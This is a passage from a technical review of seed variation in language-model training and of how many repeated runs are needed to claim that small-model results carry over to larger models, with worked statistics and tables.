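"Reliable" here also means only that the larger model consistently learned to answer in the right format. Many of its runs may have done little better than guessing, and even the better ones did not recover the original model's score.

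### A split that appears only in a larger model

The grammar task of turning statements into questions gave the opposite result. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting, on data in which 90% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule. As before, an OOD score of 100% means the model follows the hierarchical rule, and 0% means it follows the linear one.

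With three layers, the results formed a single cluster around 70%, and few runs reached 100%. Zhao and colleagues think these models were too small to learn either rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. These two clusters again remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and they were statistically significant under the dip test.

The three-layer average was a poor predictor of any single six-layer run's score. If 70% of the larger models had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their average would have matched the three-layer models' 70%, but with a spread of 46 points across seeds. Someone who compared only the averages would have concluded that size made no difference, and anyone extrapolating from the small models, which clustered around 70%, would have expected the larger ones to cluster there too.

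Agreement between seeds is even more misleading when a model is too small for the task. In the counting task, a model receives two numbers and must write every whole number from the first to the second. Zhao and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. One-layer models were nearly perfect at length 30, but every seed failed at length 60, regardless of the number of heads. Models with more layers could succeed, so a researcher who trained hundreds of one-layer models would have found perfect agreement on a result that does not hold even for other small models.

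Madaan and colleagues saw a similar case in ordinary language models. After 210 billion tokens, their ten 7-billion-parameter models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, about the level of guessing, with a spread of 0.49 points across seeds. A separate 13-billion-parameter model improved suddenly after about 800 billion tokens. The improvement may have come from longer training rather than size, but in either case the results from the ten smaller models did not indicate that it would happen.

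A different question format was more informative. In the standard format, the model sees four options and must give the letter of the right one. In the "cloze" format, researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option. The same ten models averaged 37.5% in the cloze format, with a seed spread of only 0.12 points, so they had learned some of the material but not how to answer with a letter. Across 70 other models, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92. Before interpreting agreement between seeds, a researcher should check that the small models score above chance, and try an easier format if they do not.

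### From single runs to distributions

Seed tests on small models can therefore mislead in both directions. A more limited argument survives:

1. One small run is a single draw from the range of results that the recipe can produce at that size.
2. If those results vary widely, one draw is weak evidence about the next run at the same size, and weaker evidence about a larger model.
3. If the distribution of results changes gradually with size, researchers can estimate it at several small sizes and extend the trend to a larger one.

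In the invented example, models A, B and C succeed in 30%, 45% and 60% of runs, so a reader who knew these rates would correctly predict that most runs of a larger model would succeed. With one run per size, there is a 13% chance that A fails, B succeeds and C fails, and those results would show no trend.

The third step works only if the trend is already visible in small models, which is not always the case. In the addition task, the share of successful runs changed gradually over most of the range, but successes first appeared abruptly, when the models reached three layers or two heads per layer. Below that point, no number of seeds would have revealed the trend. In the grammar task, the single cluster at three layers could not have been used to predict the two clusters at six.

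The trend can also reverse. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer counting models, average accuracy fell before it rose again. Successful runs kept improving throughout, so the dip came from a temporary fall in the share of runs that succeeded. A researcher who had tested only the narrower models could have predicted that wider ones would keep getting worse. Measuring the success rate separately from the quality of successful runs would at least have shown that the decline came from the success rate.

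Even an accurate distribution gives only a probability for a single large model. If the trend predicts that 90% of large runs will learn a task, a developer who trains one still has a 10% chance of failure.

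## Do results that hold across seeds also hold at larger scale?

Some results that hold across seeds also hold at larger scale, but researchers have tested too few for both to say how often this happens. If the argument for seed tests is right, unstable results from small models will be poor guides to large ones, but stable results may still fail to carry over. The most direct test so far involves models trained on strings of brackets before text. Studies that use small models to choose training data provide broader but less direct evidence.

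### Training on brackets before text

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained Pythia models briefly on artificial strings. In the most useful kind of string, every bracket that opens must close, but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". After this training, a 1-billion-parameter model needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same loss as one without it. The models also did better on BLiMP, a grammar test that pairs a grammatical sentence, such as "Only Bill would ever complain", with an ungrammatical one, such as "Even Bill would ever complain". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

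Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had learned from the brackets to predict nested structure, which then helped them learn grammar. To support this, they identified the half of a model's attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After the model had trained on English, it performed better with only these heads than with a random half.

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested both the benefit and this explanation, which they call a grammatical prior, on models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. Most models trained on brackets for 500 steps and then on 21 billion tokens of text, and a few continued to 100 billion. The earlier work used under 2 billion. They used four mixtures of web text, code and mathematics. They trained most models only once, but repeated one comparison with three seeds, using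 3-billion-parameter models and the Marin mixture, which is 93% web text.

The table shows how three measures changed when models were trained on brackets first. The last column gives the number of improvements across 12 combinations of model size (500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters) and data mixture.

| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
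| Average of ten benchmarks, in points | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar (BLiMP), in points | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 | 9 of 12 |
| Loss on repeated word lists (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 | 12 of 12 |

The benchmark and grammar results fit the argument. The benchmark gain barely changed with the seed, and it stayed positive throughout the longer runs at 3 and 7 billion parameters. The change in grammar reversed sign between seeds and between sizes. On Marin, it was +0.3 points at 500 million parameters, +1.6 at 1 billion and −0.3 at 3 billion. In the longer runs, grammar improved in only 4 of the 14 measurements. The three seeds alone gave good reason to trust the benchmark gain and to doubt the grammatical explanation.

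Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that brackets teach a model to find things that appeared earlier in a text, because closing a bracket requires finding the one that opened it. They tested this with passages in which a list of nouns appears twice. The loss fell in all 12 combinations of size and data, but rose with one of the three seeds. That seed still gained 1.9 points on the benchmarks, so their explanation is not secure either. However, the rise was smaller than the variation between checkpoints of the same run, so the true effect for that seed may be close to zero.

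### What three seeds at one size can establish

These results cannot show that seed stability predicts transfer in general. They cover three measures in one configuration, and one of the three fits poorly. The researchers also varied the seed at the wrong model size, since the argument is about what a researcher can learn from small models. To test it, they would have had to repeat the 500-million-parameter runs with different seeds and then see which results held at 3 and 7 billion parameters.

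The grammar result is also an easy case. Its average over the three seeds is about 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.3 to 1.8. If the true effect is close to zero at every size, the sign of the measured effect can change with any change to the run. Variation between seeds would then be a good reason to doubt the claim, but we learn little from this case about effects that are real in small models and disappear in large ones.

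The grammatical explanation also failed at 500 million parameters, a size within the range of the original work. Training on brackets lowered the grammar score by 0.6 points on the same collection of web text that Hu and colleagues had used, so the earlier finding did not replicate. The new models had a different architecture and trained on more text in larger batches, and any of these changes could explain the difference.

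Even the stable result depended on the data. At 3 billion parameters, the benchmark gain was 1.9 points on Marin, 1.8 and 1.3 on two other mixtures, and 0.0 on the fourth, which contains more academic papers. More seeds on Marin would not have revealed this. In the longer Marin runs, the average gain also fell from 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters to 0.6 at 7 billion. That drop is larger than the differences between the three seeds, but the 7-billion-parameter models also had fewer tokens per parameter and a lower learning rate.

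A single run could have given some of the same warning. For each of the 12 combinations, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the result at the last checkpoint with the average over the second half of training. The direction of the grammar effect differed between the two measures in six combinations, while the direction of the benchmark effect never did. In one model, grammar improved by 2.9 points at the last checkpoint but fell by 0.3 points when averaged over the second half.

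*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* provides the missing seeds, but for smaller models and with different measurements. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar trained models with under 1 billion parameters on six languages, with three seeds for every setup, and measured how many tokens of text the brackets saved. Among their smallest models, brackets helped with all three seeds in 20 of 48 setups, hurt with all three in 6, and gave mixed results in 22. If each run had an even chance of benefiting, all three seeds would have benefited in only about 6 setups. The method therefore helped on average, but in nearly half the setups, whether it helped depended on the seed.

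In English, the most comparable case, 7 of the 8 setups with the smallest models gave three gains out of three. This stable part of the small-model evidence carried over to 3 and 7 billion parameters, although the result looks unstable at first. The match is loose, because the bigger models in the study gave mixed results and the batches were a sixteenth of the size that Yamaguchi and colleagues used.

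### Do small models choose the right training data?

Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets and then use the best-performing dataset to train a large model. The many comparisons involved allow a broader test than any single finding. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. They ran all three seeds to completion at 1 billion parameters, but at smaller sizes they stopped the second and third runs early to save computation.

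For each pair of datasets, the researchers counted the one with the higher average score across the three largest runs as the true winner. Using the scores of models with 150 million parameters, they predicted the winner in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computation.

The order of the datasets may not have truly changed in all 60 cases. Suppose dataset A is 1 point better than dataset B at both sizes, and the small models have a seed spread of 1 point. A researcher who trains one small model on each will choose B 24% of the time. Magnusson and colleagues say that such noise is hard to distinguish from real reversals, although they often saw the trends for two datasets cross as models grew.

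They also compared the benchmarks at 150 million parameters. Some, such as MMLU, led to good choices of dataset because scores varied little between seeds. ARC Easy did so because the datasets' scores were far apart. Low variation between seeds therefore helps but is not necessary.

Heineman and colleagues used the same models to measure how much each factor matters. They define:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained on different datasets

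noise = standard deviation / mean, across the last few checkpoints of a run

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

Suppose scores range from 30 to 36 around a mean of 33, and the last checkpoints of a run have a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing the range and the standard deviation by the mean gives a signal of 0.18 and noise of 0.015, so the ratio is 12. Across benchmarks, this ratio explained 63% of the variance in decision accuracy when models with 60 to 750 million parameters were used to predict the ranking at 1 billion. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy.

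For seed tests, this means that a ranking is trustworthy only if the differences between the options are large compared with the spread across seeds. The 63% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers compared about 20 definitions of signal and kept the one that worked best on these data. Several simple alternatives did almost as well. The researchers also measured noise across checkpoints rather than seeds.

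The table gives some of their results on how well 150-million-parameter models predict the ranking at 1 billion parameters. They calculated the ratios from the 1-billion-parameter models. "Bits per byte" measures how much probability a model gives to the right answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Decision accuracy | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy |
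|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 21.0 | 93% | 64.6 | 93% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.8 | 89% | 35.9 | 92% |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 11.8 | 74% | 14.9 | 95% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 23.8 | 60% | 29.0 | 62% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 68% | 41.8 | 95% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 46% | 7.0 | 77% |

With the usual scores, small models were no better than guessing at choosing data for school mathematics, where they get almost every answer wrong. Switching to bits per byte made the choices much better without any new training. But the large models were then scored in bits per byte too, so the improvement shows only that small models can predict which dataset will lead large models to give right answers a higher probability. Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict the large models' accuracy from the small models' probabilities. They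 succeeded on two programming tests, with about 80% of choices correct, but not on two mathematics tests.

SQuAD is an exception. It separates the datasets clearly at 1 billion parameters, but the ranking from smaller models is right only 60% of the time. The true order of the datasets on this test may change with model size, or the smaller models' scores may be noisier than the larger ones'.

Heineman and colleagues also reduced the noise by averaging each model's last few checkpoints. At 60 million parameters, this raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. The improvement is modest, but averaging checkpoints leaves most of the difference between seeds in place.

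### Stable results that changed with size

All the seeds of a small model share its training settings, so results can be consistent across seeds and still point to the wrong choice for a large model. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on a web dataset and on a version with more of the duplicates removed, using three seeds at each of two similar learning rates. The original dataset did better at the lower rate, both in loss and on benchmarks, and the other version did better at the higher rate. Running more seeds at only one of the rates would not have revealed the reversal.

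Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, a step on a given dataset lowers the loss on test text by roughly:

improvement ≈ aη − bη²

Here *a* measures how well the direction of the step suits the test text, and *b* measures how quickly the benefit fades as the step gets longer. Suppose *a* = 10 and *b* = 100 for dataset A, and *a* = 8 and *b* = 40 for dataset B. At η = 0.01, A improves the loss by 0.090 and B by 0.076. At η = 0.05, the order reverses, with A improving it by 0.25 and B by 0.30.

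Developers usually tune a large model's learning rate to its data, so comparing datasets at one fixed rate is misleading. Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets using small models trained at a common learning rate, and the result disagreed badly with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset. When they changed only the small models' learning rate, lowering it until the *b* term hardly mattered, the rank correlation between the small and large models rose above 0.95.

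A benefit can also shrink almost to nothing at larger scale without reversing. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), smaller starting weights lowered the loss by about 0.05 at 100 million parameters but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. Kim and colleagues found a spread of about 0.008 between seeds in a different setup, which suggests that the 0.05 gain would easily have held across seeds. The initialization study traced the decline to two features of the architecture, and removing both restored the gain.

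*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) is unusual in repeating its runs with different seeds at several model sizes. It compared a new training method with the ordinary one at 22, 101 and 354 million parameters, using two or three seeds at each size. In one setting, the ordinary method did better at the smallest size, but the new method did better at the two larger sizes. In another, the methods hardly differed at any size. The reversal may not be due to size alone, because the smallest models also had half as many layers and processed shorter passages.

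### Unstable results that held

Variation between seeds can hide differences between architectures that become clear in longer runs. *Physics of Language Models* reports that changing the seed moves benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, which is enough to hide the effect of many design changes. One such change adds "Canon layers", which mix the model's representation of each token with those of its neighbours. In preliminary runs with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens, transformers with these layers clearly outperformed those without.

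Dropping the idea because of unstable benchmark scores would have been a mistake. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who carried out the study, had already seen the advantage in small models on artificial tasks that each test one skill. The effect was easier to see on those tasks than on the benchmarks, so the better response to the unstable scores was to change the test. The longer runs also used at least ten times as much text, which may have mattered more than the number of parameters.

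Zhao and colleagues' Qwen models are a cleaner example, because the larger model reliably learned an answer format that the smaller one learned with only some seeds. Both cases are exceptions that the argument allows for.

### How few studies measure both

Most studies that repeat their runs do so at one model size. For example, *PriFT* (2026) tested a fine-tuning method that uses the original pretrained model as a reference. With three seeds at 7 billion parameters, the method beat its best rival in mathematics by 3.3 points on average. It also beat the other methods at 14 billion, so this stable result held, but only across a doubling in size.

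*DataDecide*, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* each trained several seeds at more than one size, but none of their models has more than about 1 billion parameters. The evidence on mechanisms is also limited to small models. Trott found that previous-token heads developed at similar times across seeds and sizes in models with up to 410 million parameters.

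The existing cases are also a biased sample. Researchers usually choose ideas for large runs because they looked good in small ones, so they seldom learn whether unstable results would hold at larger scale. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether stable results transfer more often or whether most results transfer regardless of stability.

A proper test would sort small-model findings by whether they hold across seeds, then check all of them in larger models. It would need a large sample of findings. If 16 of 20 stable findings held at the larger size, compared with 10 of 20 unstable ones, the p-value would still be about 0.10.

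## How many seeds does a claim of faithfulness need?

The number depends on the claim. Researchers need about 17 runs at each scale to reliably detect a difference of one seed spread between average scores, and about 18 at each scale to show that the averages agree to within one spread. To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome at least once when it occurs in 20% of runs, they need 14 runs. Most studies train one to three models per setting, which is enough to detect only differences several times larger than the spread. With only one large model, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about three spreads or more, no matter how many small models they train.

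### Detecting a difference between two averages

Suppose a researcher trains *n* models at each of two scales, with the same seed spread σ at both, and the scores follow a bell curve. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*). A two-sided test at the usual 5% level calls a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference Δ has to be another 0.84 standard deviations away, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *n* gives:

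*n* = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)² runs at each scale

The 80% is the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. The formula assumes the researcher already knows the spread. If the researcher has to estimate it from the same runs, each scale needs one or two more runs.

| True difference | Runs per scale, spread known | Runs per scale, spread estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 spreads | 2 | 4 |
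| 2 spreads | 4 | 6 |
| 1 spread | 16 | 17 |
| 0.6 spreads | 44 | 45 |
| 0.4 spreads | 99 | 100 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with rewards for good answers, works through the last three rows. Its runs had a spread of about 5 percentage points, so detecting gains of 5, 3 and 2 points would take 16, 44 and 99 seeds per method. The guide calls a 2-point gain typical of many published results and says almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

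In the earlier invented example, a small model scored 60, a large one scored 64, and the spread was 3 points. Detecting a true difference of 4 points would take about 10 runs at each scale. Detecting a 4-point change in the advantage of dataset A over dataset B would take more runs per group, because four averages contribute error instead of two. The formula becomes 31 × (σ/Δ)², which gives about 18 runs in each of the four groups, or 72 in all.

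Changing the test can change these numbers far more than changing the model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, trained 360-million-parameter models on web text, using three seeds per method. On new web text of the same kind, the losses of three runs of one method were within 0.0015 of each other. On computer code, mathematics and scientific papers, they differed by 0.059 to 0.106, which suggests standard deviations of about 0.035 to 0.063. Detecting a difference of 0.01 between two methods on these texts would then take roughly 190 to 620 runs of each, while two runs of each would be enough on the web text.

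### Published advice

Much of the advice on seed numbers comes from reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards and results often vary widely between runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm, split into two groups of five. The groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds had changed. This shows that such a result can happen, but not that it is common, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of those splits would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The paper recommends no fixed number of seeds and suggests calculating one from the desired statistical power.

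*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) is a tutorial on the statistics behind that calculation. It includes a similar false alarm, in which five runs each of two algorithms with the same true performance gave p = 0.031. The tutorial recommends Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads and so suits comparisons between scales, where equal spreads are often doubtful.

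Colas and colleagues also advise correcting for the number of comparisons. A researcher who checks 20 small-model results at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if none of the effects is real and the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, this raises the number of runs needed from 16 × (σ/Δ)² to about 30 × (σ/Δ)².

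Other advice concerns what to vary between runs. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied five tasks and used 200 seeds for each source of variation. The choice of data sample caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order. Automatic searches for good training settings also varied when repeated, adding on average about as much variance as the starting weights.

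Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend varying as many of these sources as possible at once. For a given number of runs, this estimates the whole procedure's performance better than repeating one fixed set of choices. If the data and settings are fixed, the spread between seeds leaves out part of the uncertainty about a training recipe, however many seeds are run.

They also recommend judging a method by its chance of beating another in a single run. If both methods' results follow bell curves of equal width, a method that is better by one spread wins 76% of single-run comparisons, and one that is better by 0.4 spreads wins 61%. A hundred seeds can therefore establish a difference of 0.4 spreads, but a developer who trains each method once would still see the worse one win 39% of the time. Developers seldom train large models twice, so the single-run probability is often the more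 useful figure for those models.

### Showing that two averages are the same

Colas and colleagues emphasize that a non-significant difference does not show that two averages are equal. If the averages at two scales differ by one seed-to-seed standard deviation, an ordinary t-test with three runs at each scale will miss the difference 84% of the time. If researchers took a non-significant result as proof of a faithful testbed, experiments with the fewest runs would be the most likely to provide it.

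A claim of sameness needs a margin, *m*, which is the largest difference the researcher would still count as agreement. An equivalence test passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires:

*n* ≈ 17 × (σ/*m*)² runs at each scale

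If the true difference is half the margin, the number of runs needed at each scale rises to about 50 × (σ/*m*)². With a spread (σ) of 3 points and a margin (*m*) of 2 points, a researcher would need about 40 runs at each scale if the averages were identical, and about 110 if they differed by 1 point.

The margin should depend on the decision that the claim supports. Someone who uses small models to choose between datasets that differ by 2 points cannot accept a margin of 3 points. The researcher should also fix the margin before seeing the results, because any two averages agree if the margin is wide enough.

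*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalence test to compare two variants of a transformer, one of which needs almost twice as much memory as the other. Each variant was trained with three seeds at 131 million parameters, and their average losses were equivalent to within a margin of 0.01 (p = 0.003). That margin is smaller than the 0.015 by which both variants trailed the paper's main design. Three seeds were enough because the loss varied by only about 0.002 between seeds.

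The agreement applies only to that size. In single runs at 53 million parameters, the losses of the same two variants differed by 0.013, about four times the standard deviation expected for such a gap if the spread between seeds was the same. In single runs at 131 million parameters and above, they differed by at most 0.004. A researcher with only the smallest models would probably have concluded that the variants differed.

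A study can also report the largest effect that its data still allow. Hu and colleagues tested whether forcing the rows within each small block of a weight matrix to stay at right angles to each other improves training. In blocks of eight rows, the constraint raised the average loss by about 0.001. The 95% interval from three seeds ruled out any improvement larger than 0.0049 after the shortest training and any larger than 0.0003 after the longest. For comparison, fixing the length of each row and learning its scale separately lowered the loss by at least 0.013 relative to a standard method. Reporting these limits, rather than only that the effect was not significant, lets readers check them against their own margins.

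### Outcomes that occur in only some runs

If an outcome occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an outcome appears in a training run with probability *p*, a researcher needs log(0.05)/log(1 − *p*) runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For rare outcomes, this is roughly 3/*p*.

| Share of runs with the outcome | Chance that 3 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
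|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 299 |

The second row matches the 410-million-parameter PolyPythias models, for which two of ten training runs failed. If the true failure rate is 20%, a team that trained three seeds would have an even chance of seeing no failures. But the rate is so uncertain after only ten runs that the number of seeds needed could be as low as 4 or higher than 100.

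Seeing an outcome once shows that it can happen but is weak evidence of how often. At 1.3 billion parameters, one of Hu and colleagues' three runs with very large blocks diverged, meaning its loss grew out of control. With one failure in three runs, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 1% to 91%. Hu and colleagues at least reported the failure. Colas and colleagues note that some papers average only the best-performing runs, which hides such failures.

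### How often a mechanism appears

The same arithmetic applies to circuits and attention heads, once a researcher has fixed a rule for deciding whether a model contains one. If a mechanism appears in all of three runs, the 95% interval for its true frequency starts at 29%, compared with 48% for five out of five and 69% for ten out of ten. Trott found previous-token heads at all four sizes in a set of 36 models. Treating these as 36 successes in 36 runs gives a lower limit of 90%, assuming the frequency is the same at every size.

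Intermediate frequencies take more runs to estimate precisely. If a head is in layer 3 in five of nine seeds, the 95% confidence interval for that frequency is 21% to 86%. Measuring a frequency near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 runs. Detecting that a mechanism occurs in 50% of small models but 80% of large ones takes about 39 runs at each scale for 80% power.

Suppose all *n* small models have a mechanism and the single large model lacks it. If size made no difference, the exception would be equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 models, so the chance that it is the large one would be 1/(*n* + 1). That chance is 5% with 19 small models but 25% with three, so with three the large model could easily lack the mechanism just because of its seed.

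### Comparing one large run with several small ones

For a score, the right comparison is a prediction interval, the range in which one more run should fall. If *n* small runs have average x̄ and measured spread *s*, the 95% prediction interval is:

x̄ ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

The multiplier *t* allows for the error in estimating the spread. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. The 1 under the square root represents the large model's own seed deviation, so training more small models never reduces the interval to zero.

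| Small runs | Prediction interval, in measured spreads either side of the average | True spread, as a multiple of the measured spread (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 25 | 2.1 | 0.8 to 1.4 |

The scores of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek-reasoning models give a prediction interval of 52 to 96 for a fourth run. Almost any plausible score for a larger model would fall inside that interval, so three such runs could hardly show that size makes a difference.

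The confidence interval for the average, which *The MultiBERTs* recommends for such comparisons, is much narrower than a prediction interval and is not a substitute for one. With 25 runs, it extends only 0.4 standard deviations either side of the average, so about 69% of further runs of the same recipe would fall outside it.

Even a prediction interval detects only large differences. With five small runs, the large model's true average would have to be about four spreads from the small models' average for its score to have an 80% chance of falling outside the interval. With unlimited small runs, it would still have to be 2.8 spreads away. A score inside the interval is even weaker evidence that the models match. With one large run, an equivalence test cannot pass unless the margin exceeds 1.6 spreads, and the margin must be about 2.9 spreads for an 80% chance of passing.

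All these figures assume a bell curve and the same spread at both scales. If the large model's spread is twice the small models', a prediction interval from five runs gives a false alarm about 21% of the time instead of 5%. The bell curve assumption is easier to drop, because if size makes no difference, the chance that the large result falls outside the range of *n* small results is 2/(*n* + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. That chance is 50% with three small runs, 18% with ten, and 5% with 39.

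The last column of the table also affects planning. A researcher might run five seeds, measure the spread, and calculate that a study needs 16 runs per scale. Because the required number depends on the square of the spread, the number actually needed could be anywhere from 6 to 130. Pooling the spread from several similar settings gives a more reliable estimate than one group of five seeds.

### How many seeds do researchers use?

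Recent studies often train one model per setting, citing the compute that repeated runs would require. In Monea and colleagues' comparison of transformer variants, all the main results come from single runs of models with 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They considered repeating every run computationally prohibitive, so they used three seeds at 131 million parameters and half the usual amount of text. In those runs, their main design had an advantage of 0.05 in loss, far larger than the spread between seeds.

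According to the paper, the standard model takes about 11 times as much computation per training token at 1.7 billion parameters as at 131 million. Ten more small runs on the full amount of text would therefore have taken less computation than one more large run, so the computation needed for large runs does not explain why the small-scale check stopped at three seeds.

*SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a model on many machines that hold separate copies of it and exchange only some of their weights. It uses one seed throughout, favouring computation on tuning the training settings instead, and cites other studies that also report single runs. Tuning is a sensible priority when a well-tuned method would otherwise be compared with a badly tuned one, because extra seeds would not remove that bias. But Bouthillier and colleagues found that tuning introduces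 variance of its own, so tuning cannot replace repeated runs.

Cagnasso and colleagues judged their gaps in loss against the seed variation reported in an earlier paper, a standard deviation of at most 0.011 across four seeds. The gap between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of up to 0.016. Their biggest improvement over the closest rival, 0.14 with 128 copies of a 134-million-parameter model, is about nine times that. The improvement of 0.03 with 32 copies of a 551-million-parameter model is only about twice 0.016, and the earlier paper's estimate comes from a smaller model with 16 copies. Five runs of their own at the smallest size would have taken roughly 5% of the computation of one run of their largest model.

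Hu and colleagues went further, training models with three seeds for nearly every setting at 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion parameters. They call this uncommon at such sizes, and cite two recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used one run per method. Repeating runs at every size let them track how a small effect changed with model size. One change to the attention layers lowered the loss by 0.0046 in the smallest models, 0.0011 in the middle ones and 0.0007 in the largest. Three seeds at only the smallest size would have made that change look like a modest but dependable improvement.

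### Cheaper substitutes for full reruns

Late checkpoints require no extra training, because every run passes through them. Heineman and colleagues found that they indicate fairly well which benchmarks vary most between seeds, and in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments they revealed the unstable grammar effect. But they miss differences between seeds that are settled early in training. In Qin and colleagues' grammar tasks, for example, a stable run that had learned the linear rule would score near 0% at every late checkpoint, even if another seed scored near 100%. Late checkpoints therefore suit average scores better than claims about rules or mechanisms.

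Researchers can get many runs with much less compute than pretraining takes by randomizing part of a trained model and continuing its training, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen2.5. These runs can show that two outcomes are possible, but their shared earlier training hides some of the variation. If sharing lowered the variance of a score as much as it lowered disagreement in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' partly shared runs, a researcher who used such runs to decide how many models to train would train only 37% of the number needed.

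The most useful substitute is to train many seeds at a small scale and a few at a large one. Suppose scores vary equally between seeds at both scales, and the goal is to estimate the difference in average score with the least compute. The best ratio of small runs to large ones is then the square root of the ratio of a large run's compute to a small run's. If a large run takes 100 times as much compute as a small one, the best design has ten small runs for each large one. In the example with scores of 60 and 64, 50 small runs and 5 large ones would estimate the difference about as precisely as 10 runs at each scale, with about half the compute.

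When researchers have only one large run per setting, they can use the spread between seeds of small models to judge differences between large ones. Monea, Ramji and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* for models that pass each token through the same layers several times. They trained four seeds of every design at 150 million parameters, and the largest spread in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 0.08. In one comparison at 450 million parameters, their design beat the best version of a rival by 0.06, so they treated the difference as within seed variation.

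This assumes that the spread does not grow with size. For loss on ordinary text, Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption is cautious, because the spread shrank. Pooled across three methods that used the same mixture of training text, it was about 0.0013 at 360 million parameters and 0.0003 at 1.3 billion. Each figure comes from only nine runs, but chance would not easily explain so large a drop. Other quantities may behave differently, as the irregular timing in the largest PolyPythias models suggests.

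Small models also cannot show whether a large run is an outlier. In the looped-transformer study, one rival design at 1 billion parameters had a perplexity of about 11.3 with two or three passes, 12.3 with five, and 11.5 with nine. Five passes may really be worse at that size, or that run may have gone wrong. At 150 million parameters, the four seeds with five passes agreed closely with one another, so they don't reveal a problem or help decide which explanation is right. One more run at 1 billion parameters would be more informative than any number of additional small ones.

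### Minimum numbers by kind of claim

The table uses a 5% error rate and, where power applies, 80% power. The formulas assume the researcher knows the spread. A researcher who has to estimate it usually needs one or two more runs per group.

| Claim | Minimum number of runs | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Averages at two scales differ by Δ | 16 × (σ/Δ)² at each scale | Bell curve, equal spread σ |
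| The effect of a change in recipe differs by Δ between scales | 31 × (σ/Δ)² in each of four groups | Bell curve, equal spread, no pairing |
| Averages at two scales agree to within *m* | 17 × (σ/*m*)² at each scale | True difference of zero, margin fixed in advance |
| An outcome with frequency *p* can occur | About 3/*p* at the scale in question | Independent runs, no discarded failures |
| A mechanism occurs in at least 90% of runs | 36, all of which have it | A fixed and reliable rule for recognizing it |
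| A mechanism occurs in 50% of runs at one scale and 80% at another | 39 at each scale | The same rule at both scales |
| One large model's score is outside the range expected from small ones | 10 small runs, for a limit of 2.4 measured spreads | Bell curve, equal spread |
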